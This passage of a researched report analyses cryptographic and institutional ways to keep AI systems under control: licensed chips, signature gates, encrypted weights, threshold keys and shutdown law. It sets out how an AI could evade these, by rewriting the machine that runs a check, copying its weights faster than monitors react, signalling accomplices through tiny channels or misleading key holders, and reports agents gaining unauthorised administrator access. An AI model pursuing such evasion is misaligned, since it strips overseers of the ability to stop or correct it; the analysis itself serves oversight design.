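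Memory is the harder problem. Storing one ML-DSA-44 signature would take nearly three times as many transistors as Petrie allows for a whole block. Across 10,000 blocks, that is 1.16 billion transistors, or about 1.5% of an H100, not counting the checking circuits. A block that processed the signature in pieces could use less memory. A chip with 80 billion transistors seems to have room for this, but the share is no longer negligible, and a designer might use fewer blocks. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* reports that the version listed in the NSA's memo is ML-DSA-87, which would need nearly twice the memory.

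A Merkle tree, the structure that tamper-evident logs use, could remove almost all the network traffic. The authoriser would combine a chip's 10,000 nonces into a tree and sign only the root. The owner's computer could rebuild the tree and give each block the signature and the 14 hashes (448 bytes) that connect the block's nonce to the root. The authoriser would send one signature per chip instead of 10,000, and make about 12 signatures a second for a million chips renewing daily. Each block would still have to check the signature itself, so it would need as much memory as before.

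### Several algorithms at once

If a block requires valid signatures under two schemes, a forger has to break both. CIRG recommends such *hybrids*, as long as the schemes have different mathematical foundations. ECDSA and RSA would be a poor pair because a large quantum computer could break both. ML-DSA and FN-DSA, another planned NIST standard, would be too, because both use structured lattices of the same family.

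The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) criticises an argument made in June for using a lattice scheme alone instead of pairing it with elliptic curves. Part of that argument was that no known attack exploited the lattices' extra structure at the sizes in use. Anthropic's algorithm still doesn't exploit it at those sizes, but it does at much larger ones, which strengthens the case for using both.

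A hybrid needs roughly as much circuitry and memory as its two signature schemes combined. It also adds a way for lawful chips to fail, because losing either signing key would stop them all.

Petrie's mixture of blocks with different schemes would cost less. Suppose 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks use ECDSA and the rest use a hash-based scheme. Someone who could forge ECDSA signatures would unlock the first 5,000, and the chip would remain useless only if the others controlled something it needed to work. The designer would have to put both kinds of block on every important path through the chip.

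Two schemes are also less independent than they look if the same AI can attack both. A model that gets much better at mathematics could plausibly break both. Suppose, for illustration, that each scheme has a 5% chance of failing during a chip's life. If the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. If half the advances that broke one scheme also broke the other, it would be 2.5%, ten times as high.

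### Hash-based signatures

A *hash-based signature* needs no lattice, elliptic curve or factoring problem. The simplest version works like this:

1. The signer generates 256 pairs of random numbers, keeps them secret and publishes the hash of each number.
2. To sign an order, the signer hashes it to get 256 bits. For each bit, the signer reveals the first number of the pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
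3. The enforcement point hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published hashes.

To sign a different order, a forger would need numbers the signer hasn't revealed, and would have to reverse the hash function to get them. At 32 bytes per number, the signature takes 8,192 bytes. Each set of pairs is safe for only one signature, so practical schemes use a Merkle tree to join many sets under one public key.

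ECDSA and ML-DSA also hash the order before signing it, so they depend on both a hash function and their own mathematical problem. A hash-based scheme depends only on the hash function. Anthropic's early experiments on SHA-1, an old hash function, improved the known attacks by less than a factor of ten, which is mildly reassuring. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Ethereum researcher Justin Drake cites the lattice papers as support for plans by Bitcoin and Ethereum developers to rely on hashes alone.

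SLH-DSA signatures are large, and the most compact versions are slow to produce. Slow signing matters much less if the authoriser signs only one Merkle root per chip. Some older hash-based schemes have shorter signatures, but the signer has to record which one-time keys it has already used. That conflicts with Petrie's advice to keep backups of the signing key in several places. An authoriser that restored last month's backup could use a one-time key twice and reveal the secret numbers a forger still needs.

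### Secrets shared with the chip

Petrie's shared-key blocks would check licences using AES-256. Even a quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps to find the key by brute-force search. The licences would also be small.

But anyone who extracts a block's key can license that block forever. Petrie would give every block its own key, so an attacker would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times per chip. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to store and protect 320 gigabytes of keys. It could instead derive them all from one master key, but then a thief would need to steal only the master key.

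The security of the blocks that store 10,000 random bits doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. Even an AI with the "infinite intelligence" that Wang and colleagues imagine couldn't work out a random bit it had never seen. But Petrie estimates that once five years of licences have revealed half the bits, an attacker would need only about 2^25 guesses to forge a new licence, which would take about a year if the block allowed one guess a second.

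That estimate assumes that the attacker always has to guess 25 of the 50 bits in a licence, but the number varies with the nonce, and a few nonces require far fewer unknown bits. If every failed guess brings a fresh nonce, the average chance of success is (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and the expected time falls to about three weeks. On the other hand, random licences would overlap, so 100 renewals would reveal only about 39% of the bits, which would raise the expected time to more than two years. Storing more bits would give a much safer margin, but at the proposed size the authoriser already has to keep 12.5 terabytes of secrets for a million chips.

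The choice of signature scheme can depend on how hard each key is to replace. A gate that runs in software can use ML-DSA for everyday orders, because its owner can install a better scheme if lattice attacks improve. A key that authorises updates, or that the manufacturer wires into a chip, has to last as long as the hardware. Hash-based signatures are better for these keys, which sign so rarely that the larger signature size matters little.

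## AI systems that control their own compute

An AI system may be able to bypass a signature check even if it can't forge a signature. Suppose a program releases an AI agent's payments only if they carry a valid signed approval. If the agent controls the computer that runs the program, it can change the program to release every payment, however strong the signature scheme is.

The argument has five steps:

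1. Checking a signature is a computation, and some machine has to perform it.
2. The signature blocks nothing by itself. The machine blocks or allows an action according to the result.
3. Whoever controls the machine can make it skip the check or ignore the result.
4. So the check constrains an AI only if it runs on a machine that the AI doesn't control.
5. That machine must also be able to withhold something the AI needs. Otherwise the AI can do without it.

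A bank that checks approvals on its own servers meets both conditions when an AI agent tries to move money. Wang and colleagues' car also meets them, because the AI and the controller are separate devices and only the controller is connected to the brakes. A licensed chip meets them as long as the AI needs that chip and can't alter it.

An AI can gain control of machines that nobody meant to give it. By 19 July 2026, OpenAI agents had administrator access to a cluster of the company's own research computers, according to the blog post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

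### Five degrees of control

The more of the machinery an AI controls, the fewer checks constrain it. The table below is deduced from designers' published threat models, not from test results.

| What the AI controls | What still constrains it | Which assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tools and prompts | gates in a separate process or on a separate device, approval devices, licensed chips | the AI's own software will call the check |
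| Its host's operating system | gates on separate devices, approval devices, licensed chips, up-to-date confidential virtual machines | the host computer is trustworthy |
| A data centre's scheduling | gates and approval devices outside the data centre, licences if the authoriser cuts off the whole site | every machine that can run the AI has a gate |
| Ordinary chips in its physical custody | checks at banks and other outside services, encryption of any weights it has never had in readable form | nobody attacks the hardware, and every powerful chip needs a licence |
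| The means to alter or make chips | outside services and equipment that the AI can't yet replace | the root of trust is honest |

Most of today's agents are meant to control only their **tools and prompts**. Instructions in the prompt can't bind such an agent, and neither can a check that its own software has to call. A check that runs in a separate process can, as long as none of the agent's tools can reach it. In Breckenridge and colleagues' wallet test, access to their owner's email was enough for the agents to lift the spending cap.

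**The operating system.** An agent that controls the operating system can alter any ordinary gate on the same computer, including Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel, which assumes a trustworthy host. A separate device that displays and signs each approval still works, because Breckenridge and colleagues designed it for an agent that controls the owner's whole computer. A confidential virtual machine could also protect a gate from the host operating system. The host can still switch off the virtual machine, so the gate must fail closed. Fabricked showed that an attacker who controls the host's firmware and hypervisor can defeat this protection on servers without the latest updates.

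An AI that assigns jobs to servers can place a copy of itself on a machine with no gate. Licences in Petrie's off-switch design can't block only that copy, because a licence permits a chip to run but doesn't specify which jobs it may run. An authoriser could be renewing licences for a hospital's work while the AI assigns itself part of the chips' time. To stop the AI, the authoriser would have to refuse licences to the whole site, which would also stop the hospital's work.

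Cutting the power would have the same effect without any cryptography. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA TODAY in September 2026 that this could be "trivially easy" for a single building. But he doubts that companies would do it. Shutting down a data centre also stops every other customer's work, and a company that isn't liable for the damage caused by a delay has little reason to act.

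To take physical custody of its chips, an AI would need people or robots to rent a building and plug them in. Once it had custody, no check on that hardware would be reliable. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the AI never attacks physically, Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their confidential computing is supposed to withstand, and ordinary chips don't check licences. The only remaining constraints would be in other people's machines.

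An AI that controlled a chip factory could leave out the licensing circuits or add a hidden weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstration in which one tiny hidden component opened a backdoor into a chip. Every other check on a chip from the AI's factory would depend on a root of trust that the AI built.

An AI need not gain these kinds of control in order. Someone could run a copy of it on a home gaming computer, where no licence or gate would apply. The copy would have very little computing power, so this matters less for the largest models.

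### Copies on other machines

If the weights have reached hardware that doesn't check for a licence, the copy there doesn't need a key to run. It will keep running even if the operator signs a valid stop order and withholds every licence.

Copying a model can be quick. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 GB, which a connection of one gigabit a second transfers in about 53 minutes and one of ten gigabits in about five. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A pause at that deadline would interrupt the slower transfer but not the faster one, provided the monitor raised an alarm at the start. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks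 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

People also copy models without any help from an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, somebody leaked the weights within a week, which then spread over BitTorrent. After that, nobody could withdraw the weights from everyone who had downloaded them.

Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because it shows what declared machines run but doesn't show that there are no undeclared ones. Suppose a company tells a regulator it has 10,000 servers, and all 10,000 send valid reports. The regulator has good evidence about what those servers loaded, but no evidence about whether there is another server in a rented warehouse. To look for one, it would need other evidence, such as chip sales records, electricity bills and inspections.

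Licensing every powerful chip would leave fewer places for a copy of an AI system to run. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips had the mechanism. If one country declined, it could host the copies. Even if every country agreed, copies could still run on chips that manufacturers had already sold without the mechanism.

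Some agents may not need their own copy of a model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that an agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the small program that gives the model its memory and its task. If one company cuts off access to its model, the harness can connect to another company's. Nguyen estimates that the harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. This overstates the difficulty of stopping a single agent, since the other companies can also refuse it service and their models may decline the task. But if a stop order binds only one company, the agent can still try to use another company's model.

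### Weights that nobody can read

Whoever controls a machine can override a check because its result is only a yes or a no, which is easy to replace. They can't get around a missing decryption key the same way, because the key contains information that changing the machine's program doesn't supply. So one way to deal with stolen copies is to encrypt the weights so that they are useless without a key.

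Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights only while the model is idle. To run the model, the computer has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them. *Homomorphic encryption* avoids this by letting a computer calculate with data without decrypting it.

A toy version shows that this is possible. The secret key is the number 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the key holder adds a small even number and a multiple of 101. Here are two encryptions of 1:

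- 1 + 6 + (12 × 101) = 1,219
- 1 + 4 + (7 × 101) = 712

To decrypt a number, the key holder divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. The remainders here are 7 and 5, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

Someone without the key can multiply the encrypted numbers, which gives 867,928. Its remainder is 35, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct answer to 1 × 1. Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,931, whose remainder of 12 decrypts to 0, which is also correct if we count only whether a sum is odd or even. These two operations, together with a constant 1, are enough to build any computation on bits, so in principle a computer could run an entire AI this way.

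However, the small even numbers can make decryption fail. If we multiply 867,928 by 712, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175. But a remainder can't exceed 100, so we get 74, which is even and decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Real schemes use much larger numbers but have the same problem, which they solve with *bootstrapping*, a computationally intensive step that refreshes an encrypted value before the errors grow too large.

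With homomorphic encryption, a thief who stole encrypted weights could run the model but couldn't read its replies. This protects the model only if no readable copy has ever been outside the key holder's control.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

People usually encrypt data to protect it from the computer. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, turned this around and proposed protecting the world from the data. Paul Christiano, who later became an AI alignment researcher, described a box that works roughly like this:

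1. The operators encrypt the AI's code with a public key and keep the private key isolated.
2. A computer runs the encrypted code.
3. The AI produces an answer, which is also encrypted, and the operators destroy the AI.
4. A checking program tests the answer while it is still encrypted. The operators decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the answer passed.
5. If it passed, they use the answer. Otherwise they never decrypt it.

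In Christiano's example, the answer is the code of a second AI that the checking program can certify as safe. The operators also run this second AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

The safety argument works by contradiction. If running the AI had a detectable effect on its surroundings, for example through the computer's heat or radio waves, an observer could distinguish it from a harmless program running under the same encryption, and would therefore have broken the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI has no detectable effect until somebody decrypts something, and it could run on every machine in a data centre without controlling any of them.

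Christiano notes a gap in the argument, since the computer doing the decryption could leak the private key through its own emissions. The argument also works only if the attacker's computing power is limited, because unlimited computing power could break the encryption.

It is harder to control what the answer can do after decryption. Early commenters on the post doubted that anyone could write the checking program. One argued that certifying a finished AI from a hostile designer would need stronger proof techniques than building a safe one directly, so people with those techniques might not need the box. Christiano replied that this underestimates how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof, and another commenter added that checking a proof is usually considerably easier than finding one. Christiano also suggested less ambitious tasks, such as asking the AI for a short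 program that explains some physical data.

Checking an AI's answers works best if only one answer can pass, because the AI can then choose only whether to give it. If 1,024 answers would pass, the AI can convey ten bits by choosing among them. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting leaked information doesn't necessarily limit the harm, because agents that share a plan can use a tiny channel for whatever matters most. One bit can be enough to signal a prepared accomplice to begin. The risk is small for a mathematical proof that a computer checks and nobody acts on, but an agent that writes software or advises a company has to output far more than ten bits to be useful.

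Somebody also has to hold the private key. One commenter under Christiano's post observed that a curious operator could decrypt a rejected answer, and wanted a scheme that allows decryption only if the answer meets the conditions. *FHE can't save us* (2024) raises the larger concern that whoever controls the keys and the safety test decides whether and when a very powerful system gets out. As a partial solution, it proposes splitting the key so that at least *m* of *n* holders must agree. That would stop one curious holder, but not *m* holders whom the AI had persuaded through its earlier answers.

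### What encrypted language models cost in 2026

Homomorphic encryption was far too slow for a language model in 2010. It is still extremely slow, but researchers can now measure how slow. Three papers from 2026 describe running Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters, with homomorphic encryption: *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues), *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues), and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues).

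In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) used the much smaller GPT-2 small but encrypted the whole process of writing a reply. In earlier systems, the key holder had to take part each time the model produced a token (a word or part of a word). Their system chooses each token under encryption, so the key holder can stay offline until the reply is complete. A box would need this, because otherwise people would have to decrypt something at every step.

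| System | Model | Reading the prompt | Writing one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | not given | under 100 seconds on a GPU |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 366.4 seconds for 128 tokens on one H100 | not given |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 94.5 seconds for 128 tokens on one H100, 25.3 on eight | not given |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 4,630 seconds on one H100 | 544 seconds on one H100 |

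At 100 seconds a token, a reply of 500 tokens would take nearly 14 hours. The H100's memory speed is 3.35 terabytes a second (You et al.), so the chip can read the 16 GB of an unencrypted Llama-3-8B in about five milliseconds. It has to do this at least once for each pass through the model. Reading a short prompt under encryption therefore takes roughly 20,000 times as long as reading it unencrypted.

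That fits the range in *FHE can't save us*, which estimates a slowdown of between a thousand and a million times. The post also gives a formula in which the amount of computation doubles with each additional operation that must wait for the previous one, but the measurements contradict it. Fan and colleagues calculate that the model's nonlinear operations have a total depth of 1,290 successive multiplications. Under the formula, these would take at least 2^1290 steps, yet the whole run finished in about six minutes. With bootstrapping, the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the depth. The post is right that encryption is too slow today, but its formula doesn't show that it must stay that way.

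Progress has been quick. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an older language model, at 24.5 times the speed reported for the method they adapted. In *Meeting in the Middle*, Magri, Marsh and Gebheim (2026) expect further gains from designing models and encryption for each other. A model's sequence of operations is known in advance, so engineers can plan every bootstrapping step before the model runs. They could also train models to use simple polynomials in place of functions that are slow to compute under encryption.

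Christiano has become sceptical of his own idea. In a later comment under *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, he writes that even a tenfold computing overhead seems too much. Reducing the overhead from 20,000-fold to tenfold would take a further 2,000-fold improvement. He also predicts that AI systems will be widely used, with plenty of ways to cause trouble, long before a tightly boxed one could transform anything. That seems a stronger objection than the overhead, because faster encryption wouldn't address it.

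The published figures also understate the overhead of protecting stolen weights, because these systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable. Fan and colleagues state that their system doesn't protect the weights, and they assume that the server follows the protocol, which an AI that had taken over the server wouldn't have to do.

Encrypting the weights as well would turn most of the work into multiplications of two encrypted numbers. These take substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). The weights would also take up more space. With Fan and colleagues' settings, each encrypted block holds about 33,000 numbers and takes up to 37 MB, so eight billion weights would need up to about nine terabytes instead of 16 GB, though the larger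 size would make them harder to steal.

The encryption in Fan and colleagues' system could also be broken. It relies on structured lattices, the family of problems in which Anthropic lost some confidence after its November results. A thief can store encrypted weights for years and read them if somebody breaks the scheme.

An option that requires much less computation is to encrypt the weights normally and release the key only to a confidential virtual machine that passes attestation. Magri and colleagues note that this requires trusting the hardware manufacturer, and that such machines can leak data through side channels. This approach could stop an AI that controls a server's operating system from copying the weights, but it offers much less protection against someone with physical access to the server.

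### Splitting the computation between several parties

*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them learning the data.

Suppose the secret number is 5. The owner draws the line *y* = 5 + 3*x* and gives Alice its height at *x* = 1, Bob its height at 2 and Charlie its height at 3. They receive 8, 11 and 14. A line through any single one of these points could start from any number, so nobody learns the secret alone, but any two of them could work it out. If a second secret, 4, gives them 6, 8 and 10 on the line 4 + 2*x*, each can add their own two numbers to get 14, 19 and 24. These lie on a line that starts at 9, the correct sum. Multiplication also works, but the parties have to exchange messages. (Real systems use a finite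 set of numbers that wraps around, which makes the secrecy exact.)

This method is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and it can be fast. In the post's demonstration, a simple grid-based program ran at about a third of its unprotected speed. A language model spread over three data centres would have to send far more messages, so that figure may not apply to it.

However, the method is secure only if the parties follow the protocol and do not pool their numbers. An AI that had taken over two of the three machines could reconstruct everything. Security therefore depends on who controls the computers, which is the point in doubt here, rather than on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. According to the post, an earlier quantum scheme by the same author, which was supposed to offer perfect secrecy, turned out to leak information about the program.

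### Checks in the equipment an AI needs

Designers could put the checks in other machines that an AI needs, instead of securing every computer on which it might run. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. They discuss a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would put checks in the DNA synthesis machine, the drones, data-centre chips and the factories that make those chips. Each device would act only on a request with the required signatures and a proof that the request met a formal rule.

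DNA synthesis meets both conditions of the argument. An AI that owns a data centre can skip any check inside it, but the synthesis machine belongs to somebody else. To get DNA, the AI has to pass that machine's check or find a machine without one.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a tool called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and that it then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that require those credentials, wherever the agent is running.

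Checks like these would plausibly be enough if they covered all the dangerous equipment. An attacker who needs DNA, a laboratory and drones has to get past every check. If four independent checks each caught 80% of attempts, about one attempt in 600 would succeed. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proofs, because a very short program can check them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one of about 300 lines.

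Checks in chip factories would also help keep the AI dependent on chips and laboratory equipment made by others. It could escape that dependence by making its own, but to start it would have to buy or use other people's equipment, and they could refuse it at each purchase.

Anyone who has a machine in their own building can also attack the check on it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's keys, or even destroy dangerous materials inside it. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger these defences to disable the equipment.

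One argument that coverage will be incomplete is that laboratories won't all replace working synthesis machines just because newer ones check signatures, and an attacker needs only one old machine. The calculation with four checks also holds only if the attacker can't choose the route, but an AI would look for the laboratory, supplier or country with the weakest check.

Writing the rules is another problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA designs to be provably safe for humans, but such a proof would need a far more complete mathematical model of human biology than any we have. Checking orders at a synthesis machine against a list of known pathogens is useful but could miss a new one. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements that are easy to write down, such as requiring valid credentials to access a computer. That is sensible, but it postpones the rules that would matter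 most in the virus scenario.

They also demand more certainty than their devices could provide. They use a theorem of Gödel's to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. But a violation can exist without anyone being able to find it. The signature checks in the proposed devices depend on this, because a forgery always exists but takes too long to find without the key.

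Many harmful actions, such as fraud and cyberattacks, need only ordinary computers and a network connection. An AI could also pay or persuade somebody to do laboratory work by hand, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that AI systems could manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. Coverage is most realistic for equipment that few companies make and that has a narrow use, such as the machines in an advanced chip factory. It is least realistic for general-purpose computers, because billions are already in use and no short list of rules separates their harmful uses from ordinary ones.

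## Who holds the keys and whether their control is legitimate

Suppose engineers have solved every problem so far, so that nobody can forge a signature or get round a gate. Agent 7 has stopped, and the gate will restart it only for one official, who holds the private key. The gate computes V(S, M, P) from the signature, the message "resume agent 7" with a fresh nonce, and the official's public key. The signature could come about in any of these ways:

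- A thief steals the official's signing device and its PIN, and signs.
- Someone threatens the official's family, and the official signs.
- The agent writes a report saying that engineers have fixed its fault. The official believes the report and signs.
- The law requires an inspection before any restart. The official skips it to help a friend's company, and signs.

All four signatures verify. Ed25519, one of the schemes recommended for Governable AI, always produces the same signature from the same key and message, so the gate would receive identical bytes in all four cases. It would also receive the same bytes if the official had done the inspection and signed freely.

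Extra inputs can help the gate distinguish some of these cases. Requiring an inspector's signature would catch the skipped inspection, although someone could bribe or deceive the inspector too. The official could carry a second key to use under threat, which would trigger an alarm, but this works only if the person making the threats can't tell which key the official used. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceived official signs willingly and has no reason to raise an alarm.

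### Three keys out of five

A *threshold signature* requires at least M of N key holders to sign, so one thief or one frightened official can't produce a signature alone. The scheme can split the private key among the holders, much as multi-party computation splits a secret number between Alice, Bob and Charlie. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and any M parts combine into an ordinary signature that the gate checks with one public key.

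A simpler method is to store five public keys in the gate and have it count valid signatures. This takes more memory, but it shows who signed, which a combined signature usually doesn't. If someone may have to answer for the order in court, knowing who signed is worth the extra memory on a server, but perhaps not in a security block with 40,000 transistors.

Suppose an attacker gains the use of each of five keys with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least three is:

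*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116*

The terms cover exactly three, four and five keys. The total is about 0.12%, so the scheme fails about 43 times less often than a single key.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for five thieves working separately, but a poor one for a single AI dealing with all five holders. Suppose the holders all read the same incident report, which the AI can influence. In 90% of cases, the AI has no convincing story and no holder is fooled. In the other 10%, it has one, and each holder believes it with probability one half. Each holder still gives a wrongful signature 5% of the time. But when the story is convincing, at least three of the five believe it half the time, so the scheme also fails 5% of the time, as often as a single key would.

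The holders also lose independence if an AI threatens or bribes several of them at once, or if a signing device that all five use has a flaw. To regain some independence, they need different sources of evidence. One could read the gate's own log, another could talk to the engineers in person, and a third could rely on an outside inspector. This takes time, which is acceptable before a restart but may not be before an emergency stop.

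### Lost keys and refusals

Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder but also makes lawful use easier to block. The table is based on an assumed 5% chance that an attacker gains the use of each key and, separately, a 5% chance that each key is lost or its holder is unreachable.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the rightful holders can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
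| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Different orders can have different thresholds. If any two holders could stop an agent but restarting it took four, a wrongful restart would be very unlikely and a necessary stop would almost always succeed. However, there would be a 2.3% chance that an attacker could stop the agent without good reason, and the same chance that the holders couldn't restart it when they should. That is a good tradeoff for an agent that writes advertisements, but much less so for one that a hospital depends on.

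Holders can also refuse to sign. Under a 3-of-5 scheme for chip licences, any three holders can shut down every chip by doing nothing, whether on principle, as part of a strike or to extort money.

Losses also add up over time. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost every year and nobody replaces any, there is about a 32% chance that fewer than three of the five remain after ten years. Many threshold schemes let the remaining holders issue new shares without changing the public key, so they work with a chip that has that key wired in. Someone has to choose who gets the new shares, and if one president can dismiss and replace all five holders, the president alone effectively controls the key.

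People sometimes have to decide who can revoke a key in the middle of a dispute. Suppose a government dismisses a key holder, who says the dismissal was illegal. Revoking the key at once would let a government remove anyone who might refuse an order, but waiting for a court could leave a dangerous person with a working key for months. A gate can apply a revocation signed by the office it is set to recognize, but it can't determine whether that office has the legitimate authority to revoke the key.

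### The order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

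Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood the concern to be that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had found that other public models could do the same. It was defending its own product, but outsiders had little to compare with its account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

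According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Earlier events made the order look like retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the Defense Secretary then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays an Axios source's claim that the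 government had tested Fable before release and approved it. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, since officials can learn of a new danger after approving a model.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. The terms appear in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

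A digital signature would not have resolved this dispute, because Anthropic accepted that the letter was genuine and obeyed it. The disagreement was over whether the danger was real, whether export law covered it and whether the government was treating one company unfairly. If the models had run on licensed chips and Commerce had held the key, the order would still have taken effect without answering those questions.

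Several critics of the order accept that a government needs this kind of power. In its statement, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar point to MeriTalk and said such decisions should be insulated from "impulse and political favoritism". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result of the order as an arbitrary licensing system that acts only after a model's release.

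### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who introduced July's shutdown bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, similarly argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Such an incident could be any of the following:

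- a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act does not use cryptography or give the government a switch it can operate itself. The company carries out the government's order, and officials then check compliance through audits, operating data or inspections. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers.

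Suppose Congress wanted a gate to enforce the bill's own limits on the Secretary. The gate could check some of them:

| What the bill requires | What a gate could check |
|---|---|
| The Secretary gives the order | a signature from a key reserved for that office |
| The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | their signatures, though requiring these would turn advice into a veto |
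| A covered incident has occurred | only that someone signed a statement to that effect |
| The action is proportionate | only that the order is on a list of permitted steps |
| The company may petition within 48 hours, and the Secretary has five days to decide | the time limits |
| A federal appeals court may review the order | a reversal signed by the court |
| The Secretary reports to Congress | that a report is in a public log, but not that it is true |

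Designers could add two safeguards that the bill lacks. First, a signed order could expire after a week unless the Secretary renewed it, although a dangerous system would then restart if the officials who should renew the order were unreachable. Second, a gate could delay new rules and replacement keys so that others have time to object, but delaying an emergency stop would defeat its purpose.

Institutions have to decide who holds the key and what counts as abuse. The key would go to the Secretary, whom the president chooses and the Senate confirms. The bill fines companies but sets no penalty for a Secretary who misuses the power. Under its terms, only the company can petition or go to court, so a hospital that lost its AI system would depend on the developer to appeal. The order stays in force during the petition, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails.

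The definition of an incident also leaves a large gap. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the attack that prompted it, by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

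At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. He joins the Democratic House leadership that month, when his party takes control of Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump could still veto a bill and has encouraged the industry to police itself.

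### Developers or governments

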